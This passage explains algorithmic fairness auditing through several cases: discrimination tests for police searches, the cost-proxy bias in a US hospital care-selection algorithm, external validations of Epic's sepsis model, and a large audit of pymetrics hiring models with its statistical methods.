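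Another way around the impossibility is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to the rule used to judge them, for instance by complying with a law when they expect to get caught. It shows that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal PPV, even if the groups face quite different costs. By Chouldechova's equation, an imperfect rule can do this only if people's responses make the base rates equal. That may be a reasonable hope for tax compliance, but it is little help in predicting disease.

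*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is less encouraging. It extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist. It also proves that if base rates differ between groups and a developer removes every trace of group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the inputs no longer help to predict the outcome.

These proofs don't show that every choice of measure is arbitrary, because two goals can conflict even when one matters much more than the other in a given setting. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly avoided recommending how to resolve the conflict.

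### When success rates mislead

Northpointe's defence resembled the outcome test, a much older method proposed by the economist Gary Becker, which compares success rates among the people selected. Suppose a bank approves fewer loans for one group. A benchmark test compares approval rates, but an outsider seldom knows everything the bank knew about its applicants. The outcome test instead compares how often approved borrowers repay. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of Black applicants. In police searches, a lower success rate suggests bias against a group, because officers who find contraband less often when they search its members are probably searching them on weaker evidence.

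Becker's reasoning is about people at the margin, such as the borrower who barely qualifies. The available data, however, are averages over everyone selected, including people far above the margin. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which this difference misleads the test. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones and search anyone with at least a 10% chance. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test therefore indicates discrimination against Black drivers, even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

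False positive rates have the same weakness. Suppose the example has 1,000 drivers of each race, 100 in each group are of the riskier type, and officers search only those drivers. They search 25 of the 916 white drivers without contraband (2.7%) and 50 of the 941 Black drivers without contraband (5.3%). An auditor who compared false positive rates would also find a twofold disparity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that every measure taken from the four-cell table has this problem, so neither side's figures could establish whether COMPAS held Black and white defendants to the same standard.

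The problem also arises in medicine. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) explains why the share of tests that come back positive is a poor guide to whether doctors test Black patients less readily. Infection rates were much higher in Black populations, so this share could differ by race even if doctors used the same threshold for everyone.

### Estimating the threshold itself

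Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standard that decision makers apply. For traffic stops it works as follows:

1. Assume that every stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, and that officers search when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold may vary by race and by police department.
2. Describe the drivers' probabilities with a curve that has an average and a spread, again for each race and department.
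3. Find the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the recorded search rates and success rates.

The third step runs into a problem because each combination of race and department has three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two recorded rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. The researchers therefore assumed that each curve combines one effect for race with another for the department. This leaves 606 unknowns, few enough to estimate from the data.

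They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

On these estimates, officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as they required for white drivers. The simpler benchmark and outcome tests contradicted each other for Black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments, including Raleigh's. Raleigh police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test put the thresholds at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias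 against Black drivers. A likely explanation is that some of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view, and those easy finds raised the average success rate for searches of Black drivers.

The thresholds, however, are estimates that depend on the assumed shape of the curves. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that few practitioners have the statistical training to run the test. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a much easier method, which finds discrimination only when the benchmark and outcome tests agree. They prove that this finding is correct if the share of people who belong to the group rises or falls steadily with risk. Data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops roughly satisfied this condition.

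The condition can fail if one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. Suppose a hypothetical bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Both tests would wrongly indicate discrimination. The method also gives no answer where the tests disagree, as they did for Black drivers in Raleigh. Even so, when Gaebler and Goel applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

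An auditor with access to a learned system's code can read its threshold, but checking whether the scores reflect each person's risk is harder.

### Arguments for each measure

The argument for equal error rates is that a defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a high score, whatever other members of the same group do. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. If a court gave low-risk defendants 12 months and high-risk defendants 24, then with COMPAS's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. The gap in error rates would matter differently if a high score brought help instead of punishment, as some probation services intend.

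Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by weighing benefits against harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Equalising error rates usually requires a separate threshold for each group. The court would then release some people from one group while detaining less dangerous people from another, and setting the thresholds by race would be disparate treatment. In their view, the incompatibility theorems mostly show that flawed criteria conflict.

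Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions to the single threshold, for instance where detention does more damage in one community than in another. Their argument also relies on good risk estimates, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose half the loan applicants in a district have a 5% risk of default and the other half 35%. A bank that looks only at the address gives all of them a score of 20%. This score is calibrated overall, and also within each racial group if both groups have the same mix of applicants in that district. But if the bank lends only below 15%, it turns away everyone there, including the half with only a 5% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point themselves and compare the practice to redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to minority neighbourhoods.

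Calibration still matters to anyone who has to act on a score. If a score of 0.6 corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women, a judge has a reason to treat men and women with that score differently. COMPAS was miscalibrated by sex in Broward County, where fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. The remedy was to use sex as an input, as Wisconsin does with its Supreme Court's approval. ProPublica reported that Northpointe sold a separate test for women but that Broward County did not use it.

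Equal selection rates suit decisions that distribute opportunities. Chouldechova considers them appropriate for jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. Selection rates are also the only one of these measures that an auditor can calculate without knowing who had the trait. This is a large practical advantage in hiring, where nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. But an employer could equalize the rates by choosing carefully from one group and at random from another.

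*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing a fairness measure according to how the system is used. If a screening test leads only to a second look, a missed case does the most harm, so false negative rates should be equal across groups. For detention, false positive rates should be equal, and a risk score that a doctor will interpret should be calibrated. This is sensible, but some systems fit more than one category. A flag for welfare fraud, for example, leads to a second look and also stops an honest applicant's payments. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) offers a flowchart with twelve criteria for choosing a measure.

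Writing one measure into law is riskier. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention the bill as a warning in their expanded version of the Corbett-Davies and Goel paper. They also prove that a college that follows some popular fairness definitions can admit a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than if it had pursued diversity and preparation directly.

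*Embracing Contradiction* recommends reporting several measures side by side even though they conflict. This seems right for an audit report, since the extra figures take little effort to add and show readers which errors affect which people. An agency that has to set a threshold must still decide which gap between groups matters most, as Amsterdam did for its welfare fraud model.

Small groups complicate any of these comparisons, as they do the four-fifths rule. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to group size and report the smallest disparity they could have detected. An auditor can then distinguish a group with no sign of a disparity from one with too few people to tell.

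### When the base rate is itself biased

All the COMPAS figures treat a new arrest as a new crime, but the police may catch a larger share of offenders in some groups than in others. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group commit another offence. If the police arrest 80% of the offenders in the first group and 50% in the second, the recorded base rates will be 32% and 20%. A tool that predicts arrests well will give the first group higher scores, and it will pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrests.

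Error rates are also unreliable when the police miss offenders. In the second group, 200 of the 800 people with no new arrest are undetected offenders, compared with only 80 of 680 in the first group. If the tool flags any of these offenders, an auditor will count a correct flag as a false positive. Selection rates do not depend on arrests, and in this example equal selection rates would be the right result.

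Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem, which they consider worst for minor offences such as drug use. Practitioners often respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime, where researchers think the records are less biased. But violent crimes are rarer and harder to predict. When ProPublica tested COMPAS's separate score for violence, only 20% of the people it flagged later met the journalists' definition of a violent offender.

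Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in reoffending rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". That may clear Northpointe of adding bias, but if policing accounts for part of the difference, the judge still receives a score that reflects that part.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that measures of fairness rest on unstated and often incompatible assumptions about society. Someone who thinks that two groups offend equally often will see a gap in arrests as a measurement error and want equal selection rates, while someone who trusts the records will want calibration. The Broward County data cannot show which assumption is correct, because they omit crimes that the police never detected.

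## Audits of patient records

Auditors of COMPAS had only arrest records, but hospitals keep several kinds of record. Bills show what each patient's care cost, while diagnoses and laboratory results show how ill the patient was. In 2019, researchers compared the two and found a serious fault in an algorithm that had seemed accurate when judged by cost alone.

### An algorithm that chose patients for extra care

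Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest commercial products of this kind. By industry estimates, such products scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and to the patients' later outcomes. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

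The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main comparison was between 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and counted patients as white only if they reported no other race or ethnicity.

Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to give each patient a score. The claims included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but the manufacturer had left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

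To measure illness, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score was meant to predict. They also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which indicate how severe a condition is. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same scores. Other research links a difference in diabetes severity of that size to a 30% difference in mortality.

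The team then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Replacing cost with a better target could not produce all of this rise, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to that change. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had produced its scores, data that were not available when patients were scored. It also never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one. The models that the researchers retrained produced a smaller change.

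### Why an accurate prediction of cost misjudged need

The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. This led to the disparity in four steps:

1. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute, because sicker patients cost more on average and insurers record costs precisely.
2. A patient generates costs only by receiving care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients.
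3. The algorithm learned to predict these lower costs. It did not need to know a patient's race, because the claims already showed how much care the patient had received.
4. A Black patient therefore got a lower score than an equally ill white patient, and had to be sicker to reach the cut-off.

Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in spending, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat them differently. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

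An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have approved the algorithm. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated for both groups, which is the kind of evidence Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products in 2016, including this one, but it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

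### Retraining on other targets

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models again did not use race and differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
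|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which a manager trying to save money might see as a drawback. However, these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even that manager would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs, which also raised the Black share considerably.

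Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept working together, without payment, to build the change into a future version of the product.

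### Comparing groups at equal scores

Auditors can use the same approach on other systems:

1. Write down what the users want the score to tell them.
2. Find the exact quantity that the model predicts.
3. List what could separate the two, and consider whether it affects some groups more than others.
4. Choose an outcome close to what the users want, but which the model was not trained to predict.
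5. Sort people by score, and compare the groups' average outcomes among people with similar scores.

The first three steps need no data, and they already reveal problems in several systems.

| System | What users want to find | What the model predicts | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care programme | Patients with the greatest need | Medical costs | Access to care, trust, doctors' choices |
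| Hypothetical benefits agency | Fraud | Recorded overpayments | Honest mistakes, where investigators look |
| Pretrial risk score | People who will commit crimes | New arrests | How closely police watch each group |
| Hiring model | Good workers | Supervisors' ratings | Supervisors' prejudices |

The fourth step is usually the hardest, because the new outcome may be distorted in the same way as the old one. A patient who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs. In the 2019 study, missing diagnoses would have made Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may have been wider than the measured one. In other settings, a poorly chosen outcome could hide a gap completely or show one where none exists.

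The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what a hospital ideally wants to know. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that estimating each patient's benefit is a much harder problem.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should also ask who chose a system's goal, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents that goal. They warn that an audit that starts after those choices may give an unequal policy an impressive technical endorsement. These questions are easy to ask and would have drawn attention to the use of cost as a proxy. But only the comparison of patients with equal scores showed how much sicker Black patients had to be to receive the same score.

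### The Epic sepsis model

A badly chosen target can also make a model look better than it is for patients in every group. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospital staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

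Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, about as good as COMPAS was at predicting reoffending. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites earlier research in which 12% of alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct one.

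Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team considered those codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic had also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some correct warnings would have come too late to help.

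Other studies support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

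### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that addressed earlier criticisms of the model's method and that hospitals can tune to their own patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers broadly agreed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had the new one.

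The four health systems needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The alert had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. The model is also unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the reported accuracy does not apply to them.

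Measured accuracy also depends on what the auditor counts. For *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston and analysed 31,951 stays at the patient level and at the prediction level.

| | Counted once per stay | Counted at each prediction |
|---|---|---|
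| What the researchers scored | Highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | Recent scores, hour by hour, against whether sepsis followed within eight hours |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Correct alerts | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Counting once per stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores false alarms long before sepsis begins, and patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so the model has few chances to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. However, these hospitals had not tuned the model. Wong and colleagues got better results at sites with a tuned model, even when they counted each prediction, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

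Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But an early false alarm can then silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

Wong and colleagues also compared accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, counting each stay once, the model caught similar shares of sepsis cases among white and Black patients (63% and 60%), and similar shares of its alerts were correct (14% and 16%). But the false positive rate was 15% for white patients and 6% for Black patients. Chouldechova's equation shows that such a gap is unavoidable here, because 3.9% of white patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays involved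 recorded sepsis.

Like arrest rates, those base rates may be biased. Both teams counted a case only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), so the records would miss cases if doctors were slower to suspect sepsis in Black patients. Auditors could check for this by having doctors review a random sample of files, including those of untreated patients.

### Whether hospitals now test their models

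More hospitals say they test their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. Among those using predictive models, the share that reported testing all or most of them rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. Including hospitals that tested only a few models raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Another 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for bias.

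The hospitals reported these percentages themselves, and about half of those surveyed did not respond. The percentages also don't show what the tests involved. A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs by race could truthfully report that it had tested for bias, but the 2019 algorithm would have passed that test.

Hospitals with more money and technical expertise evaluated their models more often, according to a study of the 2023 survey summarised by the University of Minnesota. Paige Nong, the lead author, told the university that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. These hospitals may therefore have the most reason to check a vendor's claims, although they are the least able to do so.

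Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals using models for inpatient risk were more likely to test them locally than those using them for outpatient follow-up. Outpatient follow-up was the purpose of the 2019 algorithm and remains a common use. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 59% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to identify high-risk outpatients.

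## Audits of hiring records

Employers seldom learn anything more about the applicants they reject, so audits of hiring systems rely mostly on selection rates. Auditors of a hospital care programme can check how ill the patients it left out became, because hospitals go on treating many of them.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such audit so far. It analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers were companies with revenues above $5 billion. One vendor, pymetrics, had scored every application and voluntarily shared the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*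 (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company turned the results into a model for a particular job:

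1. The employer chooses some of its best performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, and they play the games.
2. The company draws a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for the people likely to apply.
3. A data scientist fits a model that tells the two groups apart. Race and sex are not inputs.
4. The data scientist tries the model on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who stated their race and sex. Each racial group supplies an equal share.
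5. If any group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, the data scientist looks for a different combination of inputs. The company says that it never deploys a model that fails this test.

A high score therefore means an applicant plays the games much as the employer's best current staff do. In the 2026 data, for the average position, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8% as rejected. The researchers don't know what each employer did with the recommendations, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

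### Pooled figures and separate positions

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the applications from people who had stated their race, and every group passed the four-fifths rule. They then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

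| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

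If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) says 26% of Black applicants were affected, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications from Black applicants. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one failing position.

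The 82 positions drew far more than their share of applications from Black applicants. One likely reason is that a significance test detects a gap more easily when many people apply, so popular positions are more likely to fail the test.

An invented example with three jobs shows how a pooled figure can hide a serious gap.

| Job | Group A: recommended / applied | Group B: recommended / applied | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
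|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 600 / 1,000 | 660 / 1,000 | 1.10 |
| Call centre agent | 600 / 1,000 | 600 / 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 600 / 1,000 | 360 / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| All three | 1,800 / 3,000 | 1,620 / 3,000 | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio is 0.90, the same as for Black applicants in the real data. But a group B applicant for a financial analyst job has only 60% of the chance that a group A applicant has, and the results for warehouse workers don't change that.

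In *Q&A* (Smith 2026), an interview with three of the study's authors, Sarah Bana describes an imaginary model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says they found roughly this pattern. But only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, which suggests a less symmetrical pattern. The gaps at the failing positions therefore probably disappeared mainly because the many positions with small or no gaps diluted them.

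Pooling records across jobs can also produce a gap that exists in no individual job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If 900 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply for the first job, 900 of group B's 1,000 apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 74% for A and 26% for B. The ratio is 0.35, although each job accepts both groups at the same rate.

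The EEOC guidelines in force at the time called for employers to assess each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor should do the same for each client's positions, and note that official guidance on New York City's audit law seems to call for auditors to merge the data. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio for Black applicants was 0.65 across just eight positions.

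Analysing sex and race together revealed more adverse impact. Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Part of this increase may be an artefact. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest rate, and splitting applicants into more and smaller groups makes it more likely that one will have an unusually high rate by chance.

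### Correcting for hundreds of tests

To test whether a gap was significant, Bommasani and colleagues used a standard calculation called a two-proportion z-test. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined, then

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

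The bottom of the fraction is the standard error. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. For the financial analysts in the example, the rates are 60% and 36%, *p* is 48%, and z is 10.7. If only 25 people from each group had applied, with 15 and 9 recommendations, the impact ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be 1.7, which is not significant.

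A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one position but not for hundreds. If 772 positions were all fair and a test wrongly flagged 5% of them, an auditor would report about 39 problems that did not exist. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts with each test's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. An auditor with five positions would proceed as follows:

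1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest, for example 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30.
2. Give each rank its own limit by multiplying 0.05 by the rank and dividing by the number of tests. The limits here are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that position and all those ranked before it.

The third p-value is the last within its limit, so the auditor flags three positions. Without the correction, the auditor would flag four, since 0.045 is below 0.05. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions, called the false discovery rate, to at most 5%, so about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants might be due to chance.

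Before the correction, the number was 136, or 17.6% of the positions tested. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this larger number may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer. The correction is appropriate when surveying hundreds of positions to learn how common the problem is, but an employer that hires for one position runs only one test and needs no correction.

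### Why two earlier checks passed the system

Before 2026, pymetrics had reassuring results to show its clients. Its researchers had examined 60 models that assessed about 400,000 candidates. They calculated an impact ratio for each model, but the main figures they published were averages. The average ratio of Black to white candidates' selection rates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8, so the published figures were already a sign of what Bommasani and colleagues later found.

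The other result came from an outside audit by Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University. In the summer of 2020, they examined the company's code, records of seven completed projects, and the full data for one of them. The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before seeing the findings. Four of its employees co-authored the published paper, but the auditors say the company did not alter their methods or results.

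Most of the audit looked for ways in which a biased model could slip through:

- The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs.
- To see what a dishonest client could get away with, the auditors ran the company's code on manipulated data about a client's staff. The code either corrected the resulting model or flagged it as biased.
- Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
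- Some groups skipped more games than others, and the company filled the gaps with the median player's results. Other ways of filling them made no real difference to whether the model passed.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed. Their finding doesn't contradict the 2026 results, because the two teams tested the models on different people. The 2020 audit examined the company's pre-deployment test, which used thousands of past players from many countries and occupations. Applicants for one finance job in one city may play differently, so a model that passes on the past players can still fail on those applicants.

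Wilson and colleagues identified this risk themselves. They took some comfort from the company's policy of retesting deployed models on real applicants and replacing any that failed, but the audit did not cover that policy. The 2026 results suggest that the retests missed many gaps or did not lead to fixes. Bana told Smith she had expected the vendor to be an example of best practice, since buyers tend to accept a published audit without question.

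Nobody has established what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pop balloons, and people who have lived in poverty may have learned to be more careful. Using current staff as the model to imitate may also contribute if those staff are not very diverse.

### Rejected everywhere

When each employer reads applications in its own way, an applicant who fails at one company gets a fresh chance at the next, but a shared vendor can take that chance away. The vendor pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for any other position they applied to in that time. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant to both got the same score twice. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is turned down for every position they apply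 to.

Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if employers decided independently. To estimate how many, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. If three positions each reject 40% of applicants, the chance of being rejected from all three is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) when the decisions are independent and 40% when all three use the same model.

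For every number of applications, people were rejected everywhere they applied more often than they would have been if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% under that assumption. Among people who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

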